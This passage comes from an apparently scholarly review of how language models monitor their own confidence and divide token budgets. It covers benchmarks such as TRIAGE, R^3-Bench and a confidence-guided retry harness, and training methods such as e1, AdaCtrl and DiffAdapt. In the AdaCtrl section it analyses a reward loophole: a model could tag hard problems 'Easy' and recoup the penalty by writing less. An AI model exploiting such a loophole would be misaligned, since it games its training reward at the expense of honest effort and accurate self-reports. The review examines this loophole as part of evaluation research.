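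The comparison also correlates a measure of sensitivity with a simple rate, how often a model asks for help. That rate doesn't show whether the model asks on the right questions, so the correlation could easily be weak even if a single ability affected both measures. A better test would compare how often each model asks for help on questions it can answer with how often it asks on questions it can't.

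### Missing self-monitoring or a habit of answering?

A model that never withdraws may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Or it may be able to, but have a strong habit of standing by whatever it wrote. The withdraw delta can't distinguish these, as the model from the worked example shows. Suppose its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and it withdraws every answer below some threshold. Only the threshold changes between the rows:

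| Threshold | Right answers withdrawn | Wrong answers withdrawn | Withdraw delta, points | All answers kept | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10% | 50% | 40 | 82% | Selective sensitivity |
| Low | 1% | 15% | 14 | 96% | Blanket confidence |
| High | 90% | 99.5% | 9.5 | 8% | Blanket withdrawal |

The distance between the curves (d′) is the same in all three rows, yet the model gets a different profile in each. A small delta could therefore come from the threshold alone. A large delta is evidence of sensitivity, although some of it may come from recognising hard questions.

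Direct evidence shows that thresholds vary for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to abstain on factual questions if their confidence was below a stated level. Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until that level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. With the most effective wording, Gemma's abstentions followed its confidence, as measured by token probabilities. If the researchers had used only the first prompt, Gemma would have looked like one of the battery's blanket-confidence models.

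The same researchers also added a pattern typical of either high or low confidence to Gemma's internal activity while the model was choosing between answering and abstaining. Abstention fell to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence pattern and rose to 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence one, which shows that confidence causally affects the choice. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), internal confidence also predicted abstention somewhat better (AUROC 0.840) than the objective difficulty of the task did (0.796).

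Acting on confidence helps a model only to the extent that its confidence is accurate. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only slightly higher than the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer every question.

Choices may not be a purer measure of self-monitoring than ratings. Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence and later decide whether to show the answer to a user. All four non-reasoning models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 points depending on the model and question set. This difference is calculated the same way as the withdraw delta. But the models' ratings predicted whether they would abstain considerably better than whether the answer was right.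 Ratings and withdrawals apparently both reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer, which is partly separate from whether the answer is correct. If so, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either one tracks correctness.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the battery's blanket-confidence models, probably has some ability to monitor itself. It kept nearly all its answers in the battery, but in the trivia experiment by Park and colleagues, its judgments of whether it knew an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The task and prompt were different, so this doesn't settle what happened in the battery. A stronger test would be to repeat the battery with a rising penalty for keeping wrong answers, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with people. If the first answers Gemini withdrew were mostly wrong, its blanket confidence would be a default that a prompt can change.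 If it withdrew right and wrong answers at the same rate, it would have no useful signal of which answers to withdraw.

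## Planning a token budget across many problems

A model decides whether to withdraw or delegate an answer one question at a time. Dividing a limited number of tokens among many problems is harder, because tokens used on one problem are unavailable for the others. To divide them well, the model has to judge which problems it can solve and how many tokens each will take.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, built a test that combines the two judgments:

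1. The model attempts every problem once, each in a separate conversation. The researchers record whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used.
2. The model sees a set of about 30 problems and a budget, usually half of what it used on them. Before attempting anything, it writes a plan that lists which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. Every problem is worth one point.
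3. A program scores the plan against the recorded attempts, without running the model again.

The program scores each plan in two ways. With advisory allocations, it ignores the plan's token numbers and subtracts the tokens each recorded attempt used from the budget, stopping at the first problem that no longer fits. With binding allocations, it always subtracts a problem's full allocation, but awards the point only if that allocation was at least as many tokens as the recorded attempt used.

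### Triage efficiency

Here is a small invented set, with costs in thousands of tokens.

| Problem | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Solved in the recorded attempt | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The token counts add up to 24, so half is a budget of 12. The best plan uses 10 to attempt A, B, C and E and scores 4 points. A plan that starts with D and then takes A, B and C scores 3, because it uses 4 on a problem the model can't solve and has too little left for E.

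Triage efficiency places a plan on a scale between a random order and the best plan:

efficiency = (score − random score) / (best score − random score)

The random score is the average score over random orders of all the problems, with advisory allocations. It is 1.9 for this set, so the plan that starts with D has an efficiency of 1.1 / 2.1, or about 0.52.

If the model picks the best plan but gives each problem only half the tokens it needs, it still earns 4 points and has an efficiency of 1 when the allocations are advisory. When they are binding, it earns no points and its efficiency is −1.9 / 2.1, or about −0.90.

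A plan can therefore have negative efficiency under binding allocations without being worse than chance. The random orders use each problem's true token count and have no allocations to get wrong, so a plan with random allocations would probably have negative efficiency too.

### Results for 20 models

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models in 30 configurations, with ten of the models run in both standard and extended reasoning modes. The problems were competition maths (AIME), graduate science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench) and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models were mostly small or mid-sized, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

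At half budget, average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones. The advisory score was higher in 118 of 120 comparisons. The table shows some of the results from one plan per set, with scores written as advisory/binding.

| Configuration | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | 0.54 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.28 |
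| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended | 0.03 / −2.04 | 0.29 / −1.37 | 0.29 / −0.42 | 0.50 / −0.38 |
| GLM 5.1, standard | 0.76 / −0.71 | 0.68 / −0.82 | 0.88 / −0.62 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| GLM 5.1, extended | 0.57 / −1.01 | 0.72 / −1.02 | 0.93 / −0.29 | 0.32 / −0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, extended | −0.02 / −0.53 | 0.21 / −0.56 | −0.44 / −0.64 | 0.28 / −0.62 |

In these single-plan results, nine of the 30 configurations had a positive advisory score in all four domains. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash in standard mode stayed positive in all four under binding allocations, and its 0.07 on AIME comes from just two sets of problems. GLM 5.1 planned well when its token allocations weren't binding, so it must have had some ability to prioritize problems.

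The size of the negative numbers means little. If the budget is a share α of the total cost and covers every solvable problem, a random order solves roughly a share α of them. A plan that earns no points then has an efficiency of about

−α / (1 − α)

which is −0.33 at a quarter of the full cost, −1 at half and −3 at three quarters. On LiveCodeBench, Kimi K2.5 in standard mode had binding scores of −0.34, −0.94 and −2.79 at those budgets. It probably earned next to nothing each time, and the apparent decline comes from the formula.

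The share of the best score that a plan misses is easier to interpret. At half budget, the average plan missed 50% with advisory allocations and 88% with binding ones. At full budget, it missed 29% and 82%. With advisory allocations at full budget, a model can list every problem in any order and miss nothing, so the 29% loss comes entirely from plans that left out problems the model had solved. Some of these plans were empty.

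### Why binding allocations hurt so much

For 80% of the problems they selected, the models allocated fewer tokens than the recorded attempt had used, typically about a quarter as many. To see how much this mattered, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta changed only the allocations in each plan, keeping its problems, order and total budget the same.

| Allocations | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own | −0.57 |
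| Equal split of the budget | −0.13 |
| Recorded cost plus 20% | 0.12 |
| Advisory scoring of the same plans | 0.21 |

Splitting the token budget equally across the problems requires no self-knowledge, and it recovered more than half of the difference between binding and advisory scores. The models had apparently left much of the budget unassigned.

The prompt's wording explains part of this underestimation. The instruction is to give "your estimate of output tokens required to solve this problem correctly", with no mention that a problem fails if the estimate is too low. Estimates that were right on average would fall short about half the time, so a planner given this rule would add a margin. But a missing margin can't explain estimates that are too low by a factor of four.

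Some sets contained only problems that the model had already solved, so that it couldn't waste tokens on impossible ones. Binding efficiency was still negative in 66 of these 71 sets. The main difficulty therefore seems to be predicting how many tokens a problem will take, rather than whether the model will solve it. The models had trouble even ranking problems by token use. In these sets, they put the problem that took fewer tokens first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random order.

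### How far to trust one recorded attempt

A single attempt determines whether a problem counts as solvable and how many tokens it takes. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the attempts, the three attempts were all correct or all incorrect for 83% of the problems, and the number of tokens used on a problem typically varied by 13% of its mean. The token counts are stable enough for the main result, since that variation is small next to a factor of four. The solvability labels are a bigger concern. For the other 17% of problems, the best plan benefits from information about which attempts happened to succeed. No planner could have that information, so even a model with perfect knowledge of its own chances could not reach an efficiency of 1.

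Some problems were probably labeled "unsolvable" because the models' attempts were cut off. In standard mode, most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per attempt on non-programming problems. Limits like this can greatly reduce reasoning models' accuracy. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a pilot of 200 school word problems in which Qwen3-8B got 56.9% right with reasoning under a tight output limit and 89.0% without reasoning, even though it used about three times as many tokens with reasoning.

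Binding token allocations impose the same kind of penalty. An attempt that needs 10,000 tokens and gets 9,900 receives no credit, just like one that gets 100. A real system could prompt the model for its best answer so far, which is often right, as the experiments with interrupted reasoning showed. The model might also write less if told its limit.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta checked this last possibility by telling three models in standard mode to solve each problem within the token allocation they had planned for it, without enforcing the limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its allocation on 36.6% of problems, GLM 5.1 on 16.0% and Kimi K2.5 on 6.0%, so scoring against recorded attempts doesn't seem to exaggerate the overspending much. But GLM's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10% to 61%, most likely because the instruction made its answers short enough to finish before the 4,096-token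 limit. If so, many of its AIME problems should not have been counted as unsolvable.

The budget doesn't count the tokens used for planning. In a small trial, the same three models could revise their plans after each problem. Replanning used three times as many tokens as solving the problems on average, so a model could easily use more tokens on replanning than it saves.

### Questions that have no answer

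A good planner should also recognise a question that nobody can answer from the information given. To test this, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta took questions from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with questions that rest on false premises, leave out necessary details or have no known answer. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science.

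Al Nazi and Roy Dipta found nearly the opposite. They replaced between a quarter and all of the problems in each GPQA set with unanswerable ones and counted how many of these the model left out of its plan. A model can score well on this count just by leaving out a lot of everything, so they also calculated a counterpart of the withdraw delta:

discrimination = share of unanswerable questions left out − share of answerable questions left out

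These are some of the ten models they ran in both modes:

| Model | Unanswerable left out, standard | Unanswerable left out, extended | Discrimination, standard | Discrimination, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Average of all ten | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

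Discrimination improved with extended reasoning in all ten models. In standard mode, Qwen 3.5 35B left out many answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, so it looks like an exception only if one counts just the unanswerable questions. The older Qwen 3 32B left out only 13% of the unanswerable questions, but the researchers ran it only in extended mode here, so it is unclear whether reasoning caused the low score.

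The conflict with AbstentionBench may be smaller than it looks. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of training, whereas Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mostly compared more and less reasoning in the same model. The tasks also differ, since a planner can skip a question, while a model partway through an answer has to stop and say that there isn't one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. Reasoning might therefore help a model detect a bad question and still make it more likely to answer.

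Extended reasoning helped less with the token allocations. On average, the 30 configurations assigned 51% of their planned tokens to unanswerable questions, and the figure was almost the same in both modes. That is only modestly better than the 62.5% that would result from giving every question the same number of tokens.

However, this test used the full budget, and the prompt doesn't reward unused tokens or penalise wrong answers. A model therefore loses nothing by putting a doubtful question at the end of its plan, which is sensible if the question might be answerable. The measure counts this as a failure to recognise that the question is unanswerable. Penalising each wasted token would make the test fairer.

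### Running the budget live

*R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, without requiring a plan in advance. The model got six problems at once (three easy, two medium and one hard) and a shared budget of 20% or 80% of what it normally used on such a set. It could switch between problems. The budget was in tokens when the model had no tools and in actions when it worked as an agent.

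For comparison, the researchers ran each problem alone five times at each of several budget levels and used the success rates to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. For the six models in the main results, this division beat the model's actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

Comparing a model's token budget with the ideal division overstates the model's shortfall, because the ideal division is chosen partly on lucky results. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem at either of two budget levels. After five runs at each level, the higher of the two observed success rates will average about 52%. The calculation picks the levels with the highest observed rates, so it counts the extra 12 percentage points as something the model should have achieved.

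An equal split also beat three of the six models when they worked without tools on the larger budget. This comparison too favors the equal split, because a problem counted as solved if any recorded success used no more than a sixth of the budget. With five tries, a problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 67% chance of being counted as solved.

On the small budget, when a model missed a problem that the ideal division would have included, it had most often used up its tokens on other problems. On the larger budget, the same models had more often stopped after partial progress. General ability didn't explain how well a model did. Models within two points of each other on a combined score from over fifty benchmarks differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in the share of the ideal score they missed.

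### Accepting or declining paid work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, put a price on failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model learned the result before the next offer. Half the tasks were ones it could solve. The average profit per contract is then

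profit = (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted) / 2

A model that accepts everything makes nothing on average, and perfect judgment earns 50 cents per contract.

All the models remained overconfident even after repeated failures, but some earned more over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly nothing.

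Sonnet had become more cautious, but no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Under the formula, caution alone can increase earnings. For example, at a d′ of 1, a model that accepts 99% of solvable tasks and 90% of unsolvable ones earns between 4 and 5 cents per contract. If only its threshold rises, until it accepts 69% of solvable tasks and 31% of unsolvable ones, it earns 19 cents.

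Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide rationally given their stated chances of success, and that they lose money because they are overconfident. The decisions did fit a threshold closely. But the model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision, in the same line, so it may partly have been staying consistent with that number. The instructions also told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, which could explain some of its caution.

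The choice of tasks makes the result more worrying, if anything. The solvable tasks were those that every model in the original set had solved, and the unsolvable ones were those that all of them had failed. A model could therefore have done well just by identifying what is hard for models in general, without any information about its own abilities. However, the researchers had to switch off reasoning to stop models from solving the task before stating their confidence, so models that can reason before deciding might do better.

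In a further experiment that did allow reasoning, ten models worked on software repairs with up to 70 tool calls and estimated their chance of success after each call. Such estimates matter for a budget because a model could use them to decide when to stop. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though the information they gathered should have improved their estimates. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and later rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

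### Predicting which questions will be hard

Putting problems in roughly the right order would help a model plan a token budget, even without exact forecasts. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) had 15 models sort groups of four multiple-choice questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Each model then answered each question in a separate conversation. The true order put questions the model answered correctly before those it got wrong, and questions that took fewer tokens before those that took more.

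Four questions form six pairs, and the score is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Random guessing would average 50%. Small models scored about 60% and large ones about 70%, with GPT-4.1 at 73%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, compared with 68.7% for four similar models without reasoning, although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly.

This mainly tests how well models predict length. A model that answers 88% of the questions correctly will get both right in about 77% of pairs, and in those pairs only the token counts decide the order. When two counts are close, a second run could easily reverse them, so no model could score 100%. The scores are therefore a little better than they look, but they are consistent with the 61.5% that Al Nazi and Roy Dipta found when models ordered problems by token use.

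Part of this modest success may not need self-knowledge either. *The Coupling Tax* describes a small program that assigns a token budget to each question using 13 surface features, such as its length and topic keywords. It picked the right budget 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.6% for always choosing the most common one.

Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models answered their own questions correctly. For example, a small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, with the explanation that it might choose Berlin, and then answered correctly.

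## Self-assessment that does not set effort, and attempts to connect the two

A model that can partly predict whether its answers are correct could use those predictions to put more effort into the answers more likely to be wrong. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this and introduces a program that does it for them.

### Confidence and trace length

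The researchers gave nine models the same 100 problems, a mixture of text, code and images. Before the model solved each problem, they asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt it knew the answer, without doing any calculation. The model then solved the problem and rated the chance that its answer was right. For each rating, they compared the 30% of problems with the lowest confidence, the middle 40% and the 30% with the highest.

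Accuracy generally rose with confidence, though not in every model at every step. Ratings given after the answer usually predicted correctness better than those given before it, with an after-answer AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-OSS and 0.66 for Gemma 4. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, at 0.82 before the answer and 0.74 after it. These scores are further evidence that Gemini 3 Flash can monitor itself, even though it kept nearly all its answers in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery.

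The relationship between confidence and trace length varied across models. The three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) often wrote shorter traces when they were confident. Several of the open-weight models wrote longer ones, the reverse of what effort scaling would predict. Cao and colleagues conclude that low confidence didn't consistently lead to more reasoning in any model.

The paper's title seems too strong for the Claude models, since writing less when confident is roughly what a model acting on its confidence would do. The result for the other models is more surprising, but the mixture of problems could explain some of it. Suppose a model is confident about programming and writes 5,000 tokens per program, but is unsure about pictures and writes 1,000 tokens on each. It will seem to work harder when confident, even if it writes more for the programs it is less sure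 of. With only 30 problems in the top and bottom groups, a few very long traces could also change the averages.

Of the two ratings, only the one given before the answer could have influenced how long the model worked. A long, unsuccessful attempt may itself lower the rating given afterward, so a link between low confidence in that later rating and long traces wouldn't show that doubt made the model work longer.

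### A program that retries doubtful answers

Cao and colleagues' program, which they call a metacognitive harness, works like this:

1. The researchers collect a model's ratings and results on the 100 problems, none of which appear in the later tests. They fit a rule that converts each pair of ratings into an estimated chance that the answer is right.
2. For a new problem, the model gives its first rating before solving anything.
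3. The model solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a short reason for the rating.
4. If the rule estimates at least a 70% chance that the answer is right, the program stops. Otherwise it requests another attempt, up to a total of four. The model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons but not its earlier working, and the prompt tells it to try a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge reads them in random order and picks one. It can't write an answer of its own.

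The judge doesn't see the ratings, because they are a poor guide to which attempt is best. Ratings of different attempts at one problem had a median standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems. So the ratings mostly reflect the problem rather than the particular answer, and may partly reflect how hard the problem looks. They are still useful for deciding which problems to retry.

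The fitted rule improves calibration in most models but does much less for sensitivity:

| Model | AUROC, rating after answer | AUROC, fitted rule | Calibration error, rating after answer | Calibration error, fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.298 | 0.121 |
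| GPT-OSS | 0.873 | 0.835 | 0.408 | 0.056 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.829 | 0.856 | 0.455 | 0.080 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.834 | 0.528 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.518 | 0.044 |

The rule's figures are probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the best of 134 candidate rules for each model using the same 100 problems they tested it on.

The full test covered only Sonnet 4.6, because its ratings were the only ones to meet all the standards before any correction. This reason is slightly odd, since the rule exists to correct bad calibration, and after the correction GPT-OSS looks at least as promising. Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest average withdraw delta in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, so it may be an unusually favourable case.

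The test had 1,859 questions: 668 from a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, 388 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 803 visual reasoning problems from R-Bench-V. The program raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%, while the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Cao and colleagues compared it with four other ways of spending more:

| Method | Average attempts | Accuracy | At least one attempt right | Cost per question |
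|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1.0 | 48.3% | – | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine: the model criticises and revises its answer | 1.5 | 52.4% | 56.6% | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing: a cue such as "Wait" makes the model continue | 1.0 | 51.5% | 51.5% | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, and a separate scoring model picks one | 4.0 | 49.8% | 60.5% | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, and a language model gives the final answer | 4.0 | 53.7% | 60.5% | $1.42 |
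| Retries guided by ratings | 2.4 | 56.9% | 62.2% | $0.78 |

Of the methods compared here, budget forcing comes closest to raising effort on every question. It more than doubled the cost and added about 3 points. Self-Refine cost the least per point gained, adding about 4 points for 16 cents, but the guided retries added considerably more.

### Ratings or retries?

An 8.6-point gain on this many questions is well beyond chance. The ratings' contribution to it is much less clear, because the program also retries, tells the model to change its method and uses a judge.

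It beat the best of the four-attempt methods by 3.2 points at little more than half the cost. About 1.7 points of that lead come from finding a right answer on more questions, despite making fewer attempts. Telling the model what it had already tried probably helped. The other 1.5 points come from discarding fewer right answers in the final selection. The ratings may have contributed to this, since a right answer can't be passed over for a wrong one if the program stops after the first attempt.

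The most direct test replaced the ratings with chance. On 100 of the test questions, Cao and colleagues retried at random, with the same average number of attempts:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% |
| Random retries | 45.7% |
| Retries guided by ratings | 47.0% |

At face value, retrying at random gives more than half of the improvement. But the gap between random and guided retries is 1.3 points, or about one question, and the 95% interval for the guided version runs from 37% to 57%. There was also little room for improvement, because four attempts produced a right answer to only 53 of the 100 questions. The same problem affects the paper's tests of its other components. Dropping the rating before the answer, for example, reduced the number of correct answers by two. Running the random version on all 1,859 questions would have been far more informative.

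The ratings helped the program decide when to stop. When it stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random stopping. On the full test, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones, so retrying the high-confidence answers would mostly have wasted money.

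One of the results is hard to explain by retries alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the program averaged 1.4 attempts per question, or about 40 extra attempts per 100 questions, but gained 12 points. The share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 48% to 64%. Giving every question three extra independent attempts, or 300 per 100 questions, raised that share only to 63%. Perhaps the ratings led the program to retry exactly the questions where a retry would help. It's also possible that part of the gain came from the program's different prompt, which may have made its first attempts better than the plain ones.

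The rule also estimates whether the current answer is right, but the decision to retry should depend on whether another attempt would help. A question the model can never solve gets a low estimate every time and uses all four attempts. *TRIAGE* treats such questions as ones to skip.

Even on a generous reading, the program exercises control, not the model. The experiment shows that Sonnet's ratings contain information worth acting on, but not that Sonnet would act on it unprompted.

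### Training effort to follow difficulty

Developers can instead try to change how the model itself divides its effort. A simple approach is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward for each token, but this lowers the reward most on hard problems, which take more tokens. If a right answer earns 1 point and each token deducts 0.0001, a right answer scores 0.9 after 1,000 tokens and 0 after 10,000. The model may then learn to give up on problems that need long reasoning.

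Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, avoided this by making the limit depend on the problem. During training, the prompt asks for a percentage of effort, and the model makes 16 attempts. A right answer earns its reward only if

length < r × 2.5 × average length of the right answers to this problem

where r is the requested effort, from 0.2 to 1. At 40% effort the limit equals the average. If right answers average 1,000 tokens on an easy problem and 10,000 on a hard one, those are the limits, so both problems put the same relative pressure on the model to be brief. A problem with no right answers gives no reward at all, so it doesn't teach the model to give up sooner.

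After training on maths problems, models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times fewer tokens to reach their original accuracy. The models became more economical but not necessarily better at scaling effort, because cutting every trace by the same proportion leaves the slope unchanged. The 1.5-billion-parameter model saved more on the easier MATH500 problems (3.7 times) than on AIME (2.9 times), while the 14-billion-parameter model saved more on AIME (2.4 times) than on MATH500 (1.9 times).

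Sorting the problems by how often a model solved them gives more direct evidence. At full effort, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of e1 spent only about 20% of its tokens on the easiest half, a smaller share than the model it started from. Some of the difference between the easiest and hardest halves may come from failed attempts that ran long, since the researchers defined difficulty by failure. A 7-billion-parameter version also favoured harder problems at 70% effort and above, but not at low effort.

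The e1 models never state how hard a problem is. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCtrl*, trained models to do so by starting every answer with the tag "Easy" or "Hard". The models first learned from 4,000 short solutions to easy problems and 4,000 long solutions to hard ones. Then they practised on 30,000 more problems, with the reward

reward = correct + 0.5 × tag + 0.5 × brevity

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. "Tag" is 1 if the model's tag matches its success rate over 16 attempts, where "Easy" means more than 62.5% succeeded. "Brevity" ranges from nearly 1 for a very short answer to 0 for the longest of the 16, and it applies only to answers tagged "Easy".

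This leaves a loophole, because a model that tags a hard problem "Easy" loses 0.5 for the wrong tag but can recover most of that by writing very little. In practice, the 7-billion-parameter model shifted towards tagging hard problems "Hard". After the first stage, it tagged 82% of its AIME 2024 answers "Easy", although it got only 11% of them right. By the end, it tagged 99% of them "Hard" and more than 99% of its answers to the school word problems of GSM8K "Easy". Those proportions are sensible, but a model could produce them by distinguishing competition problems from school ones, without identifying which competition problems it can solve.

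The final model does use more tokens on harder problems. On MATH500, its average answer grew from 363 tokens at the easiest level to 6,257 at the hardest. The straight-line fit described earlier has a slope of about 0.99, so token use roughly doubled with each level. But the model may not be adjusting its effort that finely. A model with only one short style and one long style would show the same smooth rise in average length if it used the long style more often at each harder level.

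Huang and colleagues emphasise that their method made answers up to 91% shorter than those of a model trained only on long solutions and then rewarded for accuracy. They also report a fairer comparison, with a model that started from the same mixture of short and long solutions but was rewarded only for accuracy. The table gives average token counts, with accuracy in brackets, for the 7-billion-parameter models.

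| First stage, then reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solutions, accuracy only | 3,897 (88.9%) | 8,422 (66.8%) | 17,924 (17.5%) |
| Mixed solutions, accuracy only | 370 (90.7%) | 3,798 (73.0%) | 15,942 (14.6%) |
| Mixed solutions, all three rewards | 349 (91.0%) | 3,196 (74.0%) | 15,749 (19.2%) |

An AIME problem gets under five times as many tokens as a school problem in the top row, and more than 40 times as many in the other two. Most of the change in effort scaling therefore came from the examples, and the rewards for tags and brevity added fairly little. This suggests that a model can learn much of its effort scaling from seeing short answers to easy problems.

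Matching effort to the problem also seems to have helped accuracy. When every MATH500 problem was given the same tag, the 7-billion-parameter model got 70.8% right with "Easy" and 71.2% with "Hard", compared with 74.0% when it chose the tag itself. The 14-billion-parameter model got 75.4% with "Easy", 74.4% with "Hard" and 79.2% when it chose. Each gap is only a few points on 500 problems, but both models were most accurate when they chose, and they used little more than half as many tokens as with "Hard" on every problem.

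### When "hard" means less effort

*DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and trains a small probe on its internal activity. After the model has processed the question, but before it writes anything, the probe uses that activity to pick one of three strategies. Each strategy has its own prompt and token limit. "Normal" allows the full number of tokens, "Easy" allows 40% of it, and "Hard" allows only 50%.

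The researchers halved the limit for "Hard" problems because these are the ones the model usually fails, an approach they call failing fast. They labeled each training problem using ten attempts by the model. A problem was "Hard" if the model seldom solved it, "Normal" if it solved it often and wrote with little uncertainty about each next token, and "Easy" otherwise.

The "Easy" label is based on the strange finding that models were less certain about their next token on easy problems than on medium ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of overthinking, but it might just mean that easy solutions can be worded in more ways.

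Compared with always using "Normal", the probe saved 22.4% of tokens for Qwen3-4B and about 10% for two 7-billion-parameter models, with similar or better accuracy. The researchers estimate that a perfect choice of strategy would do far better, beating the best single strategy by an average of 7.2 points. They found the perfect choice by running all three strategies and keeping one that answered correctly, so part of that gap is luck.

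When success looks unlikely, DiffAdapt cuts the budget, while Cao and colleagues' program adds attempts. Both can be right, because Sonnet 4.6 had a fair chance of solving many of the problems it doubted it could solve, whereas a small model may fail a hard competition problem however long it writes. Effort should depend on how likely more work is to change the result, which neither difficulty nor low confidence measures exactly.

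### What flat effort costs

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It always solves the 60 easy ones with 1,000 tokens each, and it solves the 40 hard ones 70% of the time with 10,000 tokens each. It gets 60 + 28 = 88 right and uses 460,000 tokens. If the same tokens were spread evenly, each question would get 4,600. The model would still solve all the easy questions, but if its accuracy on the hard ones dropped to 45%, it would get only 60 + 18 = 78 right.

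| Division of effort | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows difficulty | 60 | 28 | 88 | 460,000 |
| Even, same total | 60 | 18 | 78 | 460,000 |
| Even, 10,000 each | 60 | 28 | 88 | 1,000,000 |

The size of the loss depends on the 45% figure, which is an assumption. At 65% the model would get 86 right, and hardly anyone would notice the loss. But a large drop is plausible, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME fell even further when Pan and colleagues gave it several problems at once.

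The ten extra mistakes are all on hard questions, which makes them matter more than a comparison of totals would show. Every row of the table has a perfect score on easy questions, so someone who tries only those would not find out that a model that spreads its effort evenly fails more than half of the hard ones. Users are probably also least able to spot a wrong answer when the question is hard.

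Self-monitoring reduces the harm from spreading effort evenly across questions but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model flags half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If it makes 12 mistakes when its effort follows difficulty and 22 when the same tokens are spread evenly, the number of unflagged mistakes rises from 6 to 11. The number of flagged questions the user has to deal with rises by the same amount.

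Weak effort scaling does not reduce accuracy, though, when more work wouldn't change the answer, as with questions the model already gets right, facts it never learned and problems far beyond its ability. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at its lowest and highest effort settings on *Humanity's First Exam*, so dividing its tokens differently among the questions could hardly have changed its score.

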